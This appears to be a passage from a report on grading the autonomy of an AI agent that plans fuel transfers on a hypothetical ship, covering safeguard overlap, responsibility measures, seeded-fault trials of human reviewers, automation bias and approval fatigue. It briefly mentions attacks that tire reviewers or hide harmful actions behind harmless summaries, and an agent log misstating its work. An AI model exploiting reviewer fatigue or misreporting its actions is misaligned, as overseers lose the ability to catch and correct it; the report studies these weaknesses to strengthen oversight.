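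A hazardous command takes effect about every 100 days in the first case and every nine days in the second. The second rate is eleven times the first, although the design is identical and would receive the same grade if graded on design. If one in 10,000 of these commands kills someone, the yearly chance of a death rises from about 0.04% to 0.4%.

The daily rate depends partly on how often the agent errs. An agent that erred a tenth as often would have a tenth of the daily rate, but 27.5% of its hazardous proposals would still get past the less careful officer. That share is also a counterfactual influence, but for a single proposal. It is the chance of harm when the proposal is hazardous minus the chance when it is safe. The share fits the control category better than the daily rate does, because the category is about what would happen if the software issued a dangerous command.

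### What would replace the agent?

The daily rate measures the agent's influence only when it is compared with the rate under a chosen replacement for the agent. Suppose the ship could do without transfers for a day, return to its old written procedure, or have a very competent engineer plan the transfers. One in 250 commands is hazardous under the old procedure, and one in 2,000 under the engineer. The officer stays alert when people do the planning and stops 95% of the hazardous commands.

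| Replacement | Hazardous commands taking effect each day | Agent's influence if the officer stops 95% of its bad proposals | Agent's influence if the officer stops 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 0 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Old procedure | 0.02 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Competent engineer | 0.0025 | +0.0075 | +0.1075 |

The agent makes half as many hazardous proposals as the old procedure, so replacing the procedure with the agent is an improvement if the officer stays alert. If the agent's good record leads the officer to stop reading the proposals, more than five times as many hazardous commands take effect as before. In that second case, an analyst who assumed that the officer would be equally careless under the old procedure would get an influence of −0.11 and wrongly conclude that the agent makes the ship much safer.

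The old procedure is the natural baseline for deciding whether to buy the agent. Google's cyberattack threshold uses a similar baseline, comparing a model with a world without generative AI. The old procedure is a poor baseline for an autonomy grade, because a dangerous agent could get a lenient grade if the ship's old procedure was terrible. Comparing the agent with no transfers avoids this, but a ship that stops transfers may run short of fuel and lose power in a storm, and a calculation that counts only fires would not include that risk.

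### When both safeguards miss the same commands

Multiplying the officer's miss rate by the trip's is correct only if the two fail independently, and they may not. If the officer mostly misses transfers that overfill a tank at normal pressure, the trip will miss them too. With the same two miss rates, the number of hazardous commands that take effect each day could be anywhere in these ranges:

| How the misses overlap | Officer stops 95% | Officer stops 45% |
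|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 0 | 0.02 |
| As chance would predict | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| As much as possible | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Testing the trip on randomly selected hazardous commands would give 50% in every row. The ship's engineers would learn more by testing it on the commands that officers had missed.

Shared failures matter even more when each safeguard is good. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that one cause defeats two barriers from the chance that they fail independently. The chance that both fail is then:

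c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

c is the chance that a shared cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails when no shared cause is present. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together once in a million times. A shared cause that occurs once in 10,000 times raises the rate to about 101 in a million. On the ship, the shared cause might be a stuck tank gauge that feeds both the officer's screen and a second trip meant to prevent overfilling.

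Adding safety layers does not remove the risk that a single cause will defeat them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with several that each fail 10% of the time. If ten such techniques failed independently, they would all fail together once in ten billion times. But if a shared cause defeated all ten 1% of the time, they would be no better than the single technique. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for safeguards around generative AI, proves that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of the shared cause.

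The shared cause can lie outside the equipment. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a slippery road impairs both a car's steering and its ability to slow down, so the car may crash despite its fail-safe.

A second AI model that checks the fuel agent's proposals may share its blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and preliminary results suggested that using a different model architecture might not be enough to prevent it. A checker from another developer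 is therefore better than a copy of the agent, but the project should still measure how often both miss the same command.

Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they differ physically. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that measure different quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For example, a mechanical float that closes a tank's valve when the tank is full would still work if the electronic gauge stuck.

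### Responsibility for a known outcome

Counterfactual influence gives a strange result when an outcome has several sufficient causes. Suppose the agent's command overfills a tank while an engineer has left a drain open, and either mistake alone would have caused a fire. Removing just one mistake would not have prevented the fire, so the agent's command and the engineer's mistake each have zero influence.

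Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, dealt with such cases by defining a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the action in question. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every winning vote is decisive and has a degree of 1. An action that did not contribute has a degree of 0. In the fuel fire, closing the drain would make the outcome depend on the agent's command, so N is 1 and the command's degree is 1/2. The engineer's mistake also has a degree of 1/2.

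In a more ordinary fire, the agent proposes a bad command, the officer approves it and the trip fails. Changing any one of these would have prevented the fire, so each has a degree of 1. That holds whether the officer usually misses 5% of bad proposals or 55%, so the degree doesn't measure how good a safeguard the officer is.

The measure is more useful before an accident, because it can show how many failures a system would tolerate. Suppose the officer refuses a hazardous command that the trip would also have stopped. The ship's safety would depend on the officer only if the trip failed, so the officer's degree of responsibility for preventing the fire is 1/2. That degree would be 1 with no trip and 1/3 with two trips.

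This method resembles the Department of Defense's optional guidance to MIL-STD-882E, which rates a software defect by how many interlocks or human actions remain to prevent a catastrophe. Both methods count an officer as a full safeguard, even if the officer is careless.

Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" averages responsibility over the situations that someone thinks possible, weighting each by its probability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if none of them knows who has it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

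An assessor could average in the same way, using results from trials on the ship. A hazardous proposal would have a degree of 1 in the 2.5% or 27.5% of cases where both safeguards miss it, and 0 in the rest. The average would be the share of hazardous proposals that take effect, as in the chain calculation. The method would still give a sensible answer when a fire had two sufficient causes.

Chockler and Halpern's method requires a complete model of what causes what, and different models of the same event can give different answers. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A model that ignores timing gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2, while one that includes timing gives Billy 0 and Suzy either 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical situations it allows. People's judgements about causes also depend on what they consider normal, and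 *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a version of the definition that accounts for this. For example, an investigator might reasonably treat a sleeping officer differently from one who read a misleading screen.

### How much the officer contributes

Instead of asking about a known outcome, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, asked how much a person adds, on average, to decisions made with a machine. They criticised the 1/(N + 1) measure as a design tool because it looks back at one fixed set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over many possible future events. Their own measure uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

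human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and the machine finally take, and Y is the machine's output, meaning all its measurements, conclusions and recommendations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before Y is known, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of that output.

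Suppose the fuel agent recommends a transfer half the time and waiting the other half, and the officer is equally likely to overrule either recommendation. H(Z) is then 1 bit. If the officer follows the agent 90% of the time, the uncertainty remaining once the recommendation is known is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the officer's share is 47%.

| How often the officer follows the agent | Officer's share |
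|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The share measures how much the officer changes the action but not whether the change is an improvement. An officer who overrules the agent at random 10% of the time has a share of 47%, while one who overrules only the 1% of recommendations that are dangerous has a share of 8%, despite being the better safeguard.

The measure also works badly if the agent only ever recommends going ahead and the analyst has no record of its readings. Knowing the recommendation then removes no uncertainty, so the measure assigns a share of 100% to an officer who refuses one proposal in 500.

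Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They assumed the person was perfectly rational and knew how reliable the weapon was. When the weapon was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the person's share fell below 20%, even though the person could always overrule it. The share rose when the person and the weapon's designers disagreed about how bad each kind of mistake was, because the person then relied less on its classifications.

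If Douer and Meyer ignored timing, the human's share could be the same whether the weapon waited for approval or acted unless someone stopped it. They concluded that simply requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading. Likewise, an approval button and an override button on the ship might give the officer equal influence, although an analyst could put the two designs in different control categories.

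An analyst needs many decisions made under stable conditions to calculate the share. If an officer reads proposals carefully in the morning but hardly at all after 150 of them, conditions are not stable, and the analyst would need separate figures for the start and end of the watch. Real officers are also not perfectly rational, and Douer and Meyer (2019) asked in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* whether the model can predict what people actually do.

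Entropy cannot measure influence over a single fire, because one event does not reveal the probabilities. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for such cases. The first compares the judgement the person should have reached using all the information with the judgements supported by the person's information alone and by the machine's alone. The second scores how reasonable the person's choice was, using e^(value of the choice − value of the best choice). If approving a transfer was worth 2 units less than refusing it, the approval scores e^−2, or about 14%. But the score depends on the units someone chooses, and doubling every value would reduce it to about 2%.

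### Following an effect through later decisions

A bad command can also cause harm through the decisions that follow it. If the fuel agent overfills one tank, it may then propose emptying another, and the officer may approve the second command because of the first. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) divides the effect of changing one action into the part that passes through everyone's later decisions and the part that passes through later conditions.

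Researchers tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment in which an AI recommended treatments and a clinician could override them. In one case where treatment failed, they estimated that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37.4 came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 44.6 came from the change in the patient's condition.

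Triantafyllou and colleagues then split the first part between the AI and the clinician using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants. It adds the participants one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the total. Suppose a safer first command on the ship would have reduced the chance of a fire by 0.30 through its effect on the later decisions of the agent and the officer. Changing only the agent's later decisions would have reduced it by 0.10, and changing only the officer's would have reduced it by 0.04.

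| Order | Agent's contribution | Officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Officer first | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The averages add to 0.30, whereas the separate effects of 0.10 and 0.04 add to 0.14. In the sepsis experiments, such separate effects differed from the total by up to 95%.

As the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, the AI's share of this part of the effect rose and the clinician's fell, reaching zero at complete trust. An assessor would want roughly this behavior from a measure of effective authority, because the AI's share grew while its formal role stayed the same.

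However, the method relies on facts that data alone cannot settle. Suppose 10% of voyages have a fire under command A and 10% under command B. The same voyages might burn under either command, in which case B would not have saved any ship that burned under A. Or entirely different voyages might burn under each command, in which case B would have saved every ship that burned under A. The records would look identical in both cases, because each voyage gets only one of the two commands.

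Triantafyllou and colleagues got a single answer by assuming that the hidden sources of randomness were independent and that their effects followed a certain order. They acknowledged that such assumptions often don't hold in practice, and suggested that future work could report a range instead.

| Measure | What an assessor learns | What it requires | Main weakness for grading |
|---|---|---|---|
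| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | How close an outcome was to depending on one action | A complete causal model | Ignores how reliable each safeguard is, unless the assessor averages over situations |
| Douer and Meyer's human share | How far a person determines the final action, on average | Many decisions under stable conditions | Treats good and bad refusals alike |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues' decomposition | How an action's effect passes through later decisions and conditions | A causal model with assumptions that data cannot confirm | Different models can fit the same records |

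The chain calculation seems more useful for grading than any of these formal measures, provided the project measures how much the safeguards' misses overlap. The formal measures are better suited to investigating an accident or explaining a surprising result from the chain calculation.

### Measuring influence with a randomised trial

Experimenters can estimate an AI's average influence by randomly assigning some people to use it and others to use a stated alternative, then comparing the results. They don't need to know what would have happened otherwise in any particular case. AI safety researchers call this an uplift trial when it measures how much an AI helps people do something dangerous.

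*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The measured influence of AI access on the completion rate was therefore −1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

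So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is also limited to models from mid-2025 and to novices, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse. Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models.

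The ship's crew could run a similar trial in a simulator, with the agent planning transfers on some days and the old procedure on others. Randomising whole days would be better than randomising single commands, because an officer who has stopped reading the agent's proposals may also read an engineer's less carefully for the rest of the watch. Fires would be too rare to count, so the trial would count hazardous commands that take effect.

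If the true rates were 0.11 a day with the agent and 0.02 with the old procedure, about 126 simulated days of each would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the officer stayed alert and the rate with the agent were 0.01, the same chance would require about 2,350 days of each. A short trial could therefore detect a large increase in the rate, but would probably miss a small decrease.

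### Averages can hide rare disasters

Suppose the old procedure lets 7.3 hazardous commands take effect each year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone. The agent halves that number. But once every 20 years, when bad weather coincides with a failed sensor, it proposes a sequence of commands that gets past both safeguards and has a one in ten chance of killing someone.

| | Old procedure | Agent |
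|---|---|---|
| Hazardous commands or sequences taking effect each year | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Yearly chance of a death | 0.07% | 0.54% |

On average, the agent reduces the number of hazardous commands, yet it makes a death about seven times more likely. There is a 95% chance that the rare sequence would never occur in a year-long trial. Even in a much longer trial, the average would look good if the analysts counted the sequence as just one more hazardous command.

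Assessors can reduce this problem by estimating influence separately for each level of severity and each important situation, and by deliberately testing unusual situations. For a fatal hazard, the share of commands that get past the safeguards in the worst plausible conditions should count for more than the yearly average.

### From influence to a control category

MIL-STD-882E gives no numerical cut-offs for its control categories, so any rule for assigning a category based on an agent's influence is a proposal that goes beyond the standard. According to the standard's notes, category 2 allows for other safety systems that can "partially mitigate" a failure, and category 3 is based on the assumption that fault detection is "adequate", but the notes give no percentage for either.

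A navy could propose that category 3 requires the officer and the trip together to stop at least 90% of hazardous commands. The ship with the alert officer would meet that minimum by stopping 97.5%, and the other ship would miss it at 72.5%. But minimums of 80% or 97% would also separate the two ships, and the standard gives no basis for choosing among them. The navy would have to justify its choice and get formal approval for the tailored definition.

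If the navy instead set the limit by how many accidents it could tolerate, an agent that rarely makes mistakes could have weaker safeguards, and the category would no longer describe only control.

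## How often do people stop an agent's mistakes?

If a navy wants category 3 to depend on the share of hazardous commands stopped, it needs to know what share the officer stops. Engineers can test the pressure trip and the approval button directly, so where a person approves an agent's actions, most disputed grades will probably depend on whether that person reads the proposals.

The ship's log alone is not enough to settle such a dispute. It shows which proposals the officer refused, but dangerous proposals that the officer approved look the same as safe ones unless something goes wrong. The log could show six refusals in a month whether the agent had made six dangerous proposals or sixty.

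A seeded-fault trial provides the missing total. Experimenters insert known bad proposals among the agent's real ones and count how many the officer stops.

### Running the trial

A seeded proposal must look real to the officer but be unable to start a fire. The valve controller could discard each seeded command once the officer has answered. Engineers should test this with the fuel lines empty, since a seeded command that got through would be as dangerous as a real one.

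The choice of faults can greatly change the stop rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The same people using the same screen would therefore have had a stop rate of 12% in a trial that seeded only airport calls and 79% in one that seeded only public posts.

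The ship's faults should therefore cover every known route to a fire, in obvious and subtle versions. The file of proposals that officers have refused contains only mistakes that officers notice. Engineers could find others by checking every proposal in a set of simulated voyages. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent's work was correct, contained a plausible defect with no outward sign, or contained a defect that caused a visible failure. On the ship, a misread tank would be hard to catch if the agent's summary repeated the error, and easier if a gauge on the officer's screen contradicted it.

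Seeding faults quickly shortens the trial but makes it less realistic. The agent makes 0.4 hazardous proposals a day. Adding 20 seeded faults a day would finish a 200-fault trial in ten days, but bad proposals would be about 50 times as common as usual, and an officer who sees them that often will start looking for them. Adding two a day would take 100 days and make bad proposals six times as common as usual, which seems a reasonable compromise. Radiology researchers have the same problem. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, partly to study how such a high share affects the people reading them.

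Officers should know about these trials, but not when a fault will come or what it will look like. Complete secrecy would be hard to keep for 100 days, and an officer who discovered the trial might start treating every odd proposal as a test. An announcement will probably make officers more careful, so the result should be treated as a best case. Continuing to seed faults after the trial can reduce this error, because officers then do their normal work under the same warning.

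An officer may notice only part of a problem, so the experimenters have to decide beforehand what counts as stopping it. They could count a fault as stopped only if no hazardous command would have reached the pressure trip:

| What the officer does | Stopped? | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the proposal and names the fault | Yes | The time it took |
| Refuses it for an unrelated reason | Yes | The reason, since luck may not recur |
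| Approves it, then cancels before the valve would have moved | Yes | How much time was left |
| Reduces the amount of fuel, but the tank would still overflow | No | That the officer noticed something |
| Sends it back, then approves a revised version that is still dangerous | No | What the agent changed |
| Approves it, but tells an engineer that it looks odd | No | Why the officer did not act on the doubt |

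The last column matters because recognising a problem and acting on it are separate skills. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents sometimes received wrong advice, and the researchers scored each resident's diagnosis separately from the recommended treatment plan. An officer who recognises an overfilled tank but still approves the transfer may need more authority to delay transfers, and training in reading the gauges would not help.

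Suppose the ship's officers stop 90 of the 200 seeded faults, or 45%. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 52%. That is precise enough to reject a claim that they stop 95% of faults.

The interval is too narrow if all the results came from a few officers. If four officers face 50 faults each, and the correlation between one officer's results is 0.1, the 200 faults carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 28% to 62%. The average also doesn't show whether officers stop fewer faults as the watch goes on. Officers who stop 60 of 100 faults early on and 30 of 100 after reviewing 150 proposals would also average 45%.

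The experimenters also need to count how often people refuse sound proposals, because someone who refused 45% of all proposals without reading them would stop about 45% of the faults.

### How people respond to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that measured this bias in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

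| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than the fuel agent, so these figures do not predict what would happen in a hospital or on a ship. They are still a good reason not to assume that a qualified person will overrule bad advice.

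People may let an agent's mistakes through partly because stopping them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer. A fuel officer who can approve with one button but must justify each refusal in writing has a similar incentive to approve.

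People who review the actions of language-model agents also miss many bad ones. In Yan's study, participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of those that exceeded the request, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They may have allowed some of the other 40% by preference, since a user might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used unsafe actions that broke the user's stated restrictions, so each decision had a right answer. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe actions.

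Reviewers may also check an agent's work against the agent's own account of it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. When one participant was ordering food, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. The fuel agent's tank summary could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

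*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of real incidents in which agents damaged files, and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the effects clear. Some reports fall in both groups. These reports can't be used to estimate how often people stop agents' mistakes, because people rarely report a mistake that was caught in time.

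Asking people how well they catch an agent's mistakes would be a poor substitute for testing them. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me*, users were often unaware of lapses. Yan's participants reported high control under every permission design, including the one that blocked the least.

### Evidence that review can work

Trained people doing their own jobs seem to resist bad advice better than many experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without, all four of which used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, and the evidence was much weaker in the studies that gave experts realistic tasks. A fuel officer is more like these experts than like the online workers.

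*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar advantage for experience. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much worse, so a navy should not grant category 3 based on an officer's years at sea.

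Better screens can also help. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, each used by 20 people. The most elaborate showed the user's original restriction word for word, along with the combined effect of the proposed action and earlier steps. The last column applies the study's median decision times to the fuel agent's 200 daily proposals.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision | Time for 200 decisions |
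|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 54 minutes |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 78 minutes |
| Details, restriction and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 129 minutes |
| The same facts with the combined effect stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 111 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference between their stop rates could be due to chance. The better screens also led people to refuse more safe actions. At these rates, the ship's officers would refuse about 28 safe transfers a day with the most elaborate screen, compared to 17 with the short description.

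*From Watching to Steering* (2026) also reports that a clearer display of a coding agent's steps helped people find errors and their causes more quickly and accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their own redesigned display with 12 participants, who found errors faster but did not make meaningfully more accurate final judgements. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A project that redesigns the officer's screen should therefore repeat the seeded-fault trial, because officers could like the new screen and work faster but miss just as many faults.

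### How carmakers test human control

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, already includes human control in its grades. Engineers combine a hazard's severity, drivers' exposure to it and its controllability to decide how rigorous their work must be. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Its four classes run from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. Hazards that drivers can control more easily need less rigorous engineering, so the required rigor depends partly on evidence about drivers.

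Carmakers can get that evidence from a trial. The EU-funded RESPONSE project developed a voluntary code of practice for driver assistance systems, according to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. Under the code, if all 20 test drivers control a fault, the company can claim that at least 85% of drivers would, which is enough for class C2. If the true share were only 85%, the chance of all 20 succeeding would be 0.85^20, or about 0.04.

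BMW researchers pointed out in *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021) that 19 drivers would be enough, and worked out how many more a company needs if some of them fail. The same arithmetic gives these minimum numbers:

| Share of drivers to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
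| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The researchers considered trials with more than 100 drivers impractical and recommended expert assessment for the highest claims. They also advised against adding ten drivers in response to a failure. A company should choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures before the trial starts.

A navy could use the same table for seeded faults. To support a 99% stop rate, its officers would have to stop 299 faults out of 299, which would take about five months at two faults a day. The carmakers' rule uses 20 different drivers, so its result applies to drivers in general, but showing 20 faults to one officer supports a claim about that officer only.

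A trial also has to include moments when people are inattentive. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested 20 drivers on roads in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift out of its lane twice, once with a warning and once without. Every participant regained control, although several put a wheel over the lane marking. For safety and consistency, the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention. The trial therefore showed that attentive drivers could correct the fault, but it did not measure how often drivers pay attention. Some participants said afterwards that they did not have to watch the road constantly, partly because the system performed well.

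Under the code for automated driving from the European carmakers' research body EUCAR (2022), companies can approve controllability based on customer trials, expert assessment or both. After launch, they are supposed to check whether drivers have lost skills, misused the system or changed their behaviour over time. The ship's first trial would need similar follow-up, because an officer may review the agent's proposals differently after a year of using it than after a week.

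### A more reliable agent can gain authority

An officer who finds nothing wrong for weeks has less reason to read the next proposal carefully. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identified this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of asking users to approve each action.

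Declining vigilance can cancel the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an update makes the fuel agent ten times as reliable, and the officer gradually stops reading its proposals:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous proposals a day | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Share the officer stops | 95% | 45% |
| Hazardous commands that get past the officer each day | 0.02 | 0.022 |

The new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the officer is now eleven times as likely to let each hazardous proposal through, so slightly more mistakes reach the pressure trip than before. The new version therefore has more effective authority and could warrant a stricter grade than the version it replaced.

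The size of this decline is uncertain. Every radiologist in Dratsch's experiment saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the results cannot show how much that good start contributed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who handles hundreds of routine requests may miss a dangerous one that a reviewer with only five would catch, so sending fewer actions for approval can be safer. In Yan's study, however, people who set standing rules in advance saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who reviewed everything. The two groups saw different sets of prompts, though, and spent only about two minutes making decisions, which is too short to test fatigue.

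The ship could measure the decline by continuing to seed one fault a day. If officers still stopped 95% of faults, they would miss three or more in about 1% of ten-day periods, so three misses would be an early warning. The seeded faults might also keep officers alert by preventing bad proposals from becoming very rare.

A test with randomly timed faults would still overstate how well officers could stop an agent that was trying to mislead them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Google DeepMind has warned of attacks designed to tire reviewers or hide harmful actions behind harmless-looking summaries. If tests show that the fuel agent could do this, the experimenters should put some faults near the end of the watch, give them the most convincing explanations they can write, and base the grade on how many of those faults the officers stop.

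## How could design and behaviour be combined in one grade?

A seeded-fault trial might show that officers stop only 45% of dangerous proposals on a ship whose design documents put the fuel agent in category 3. The navy needs one grade to decide how much checking to pay for, so it needs a rule for combining the two kinds of evidence. There are four obvious candidates:

- Design alone: the grade comes from the installed system and its intended use, whatever the trials show.
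- Behaviour alone: the grade comes from trials and records, whatever the design.
- The stricter of the two: analysts work out both grades and use the one that demands more checking.
- Earned relaxation: the agent starts with a design-derived grade that credits only the limits builders can enforce. Good behaviour relaxes it once the evidence meets a standard that the navy set beforehand, and bad behaviour can make it stricter at any time.

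To see where the rules disagree, suppose the ship now has a second trip, for overfilled tanks. Every known route to a fire then has a trip and an officer in the way, so category 3 depends on whether the officers stop enough dangerous proposals. The navy requires them to stop at least 90%. The usual design-derived grade is 3 because it is based on the assumption that they will, while a grade based only on enforceable limits is 2.

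| What people know about the ship | Design alone | Behaviour alone | Stricter of the two | Earned relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has run a trial | 3 | No grade | 3 | 2 |
| Officers stop 198 of 200 seeded faults | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Officers stop 90 of 200 seeded faults | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A year passes without a fire, but nobody seeds any faults | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Officers stop 198 of 200, but a technician has left the agent connected to the valve controller | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

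A grade based only on design is wrong when officers miss most of the faults. Grading only by behaviour is impossible before the trials, and the grade won't reflect the technician's mistake until the agent uses the connection. It may also be too favourable after a quiet year in which nobody tested the officers.

Using the stricter of the design and behaviour grades corrects these errors, but only after somebody has looked for them. An untested ship keeps its 3, so a supplier who expects a bad result has a reason not to run the trial. Starting from the strict design-derived grade of 2 would remove that incentive, but then a ship could never get a 3, even if its officers stopped every fault, because the stricter of 2 and 3 is always 2.

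Earned relaxation avoids both problems by treating missing evidence differently:

final grade = min(L, B)

L is the grade the design would get if every safeguard worked as intended, and B is the grade the evidence about behaviour supports. Until that evidence meets the standard, B cannot be higher than the strict design-derived grade, which is 2 here. An agent that opens valves itself has an L of 2 at best, so no record of good conduct can raise its grade to 3. As with Britain's self-driving test, relief requires both a suitable design and suitable performance. The rule seems compatible with MIL-STD-882E's guidance on tailoring, because the result is never more lenient than the usual design-derived grade.

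The main drawback of this approach is that good officers may fail a small trial. Passing either a trial of 29 faults with no misses allowed or a trial of 200 faults with up to 12 misses allowed would support a claim that officers stop at least 90% of dangerous proposals. If the faults are independent, officers who stop 97% would fail the first trial about 59% of the time and the second about 1% of the time.

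### From contract to service

The navy has to budget for development tasks before the fuel agent exists. Under earned relaxation, the contract would provisionally place the agent in category 2 and state separate prices for the work at categories 2 and 3. The supplier then couldn't treat a later change of grade as an unforeseen extra.

Officers can start trials before the agent can, because engineers can write the seeded faults themselves. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends starting with mostly emulated components and adding simulators and real equipment as a system matures. The navy could put officers at a simulated fuel console in the first months of the project. A good result would justify postponing the code analysis, but cancelling it would have to wait until the officers had worked with the real agent.

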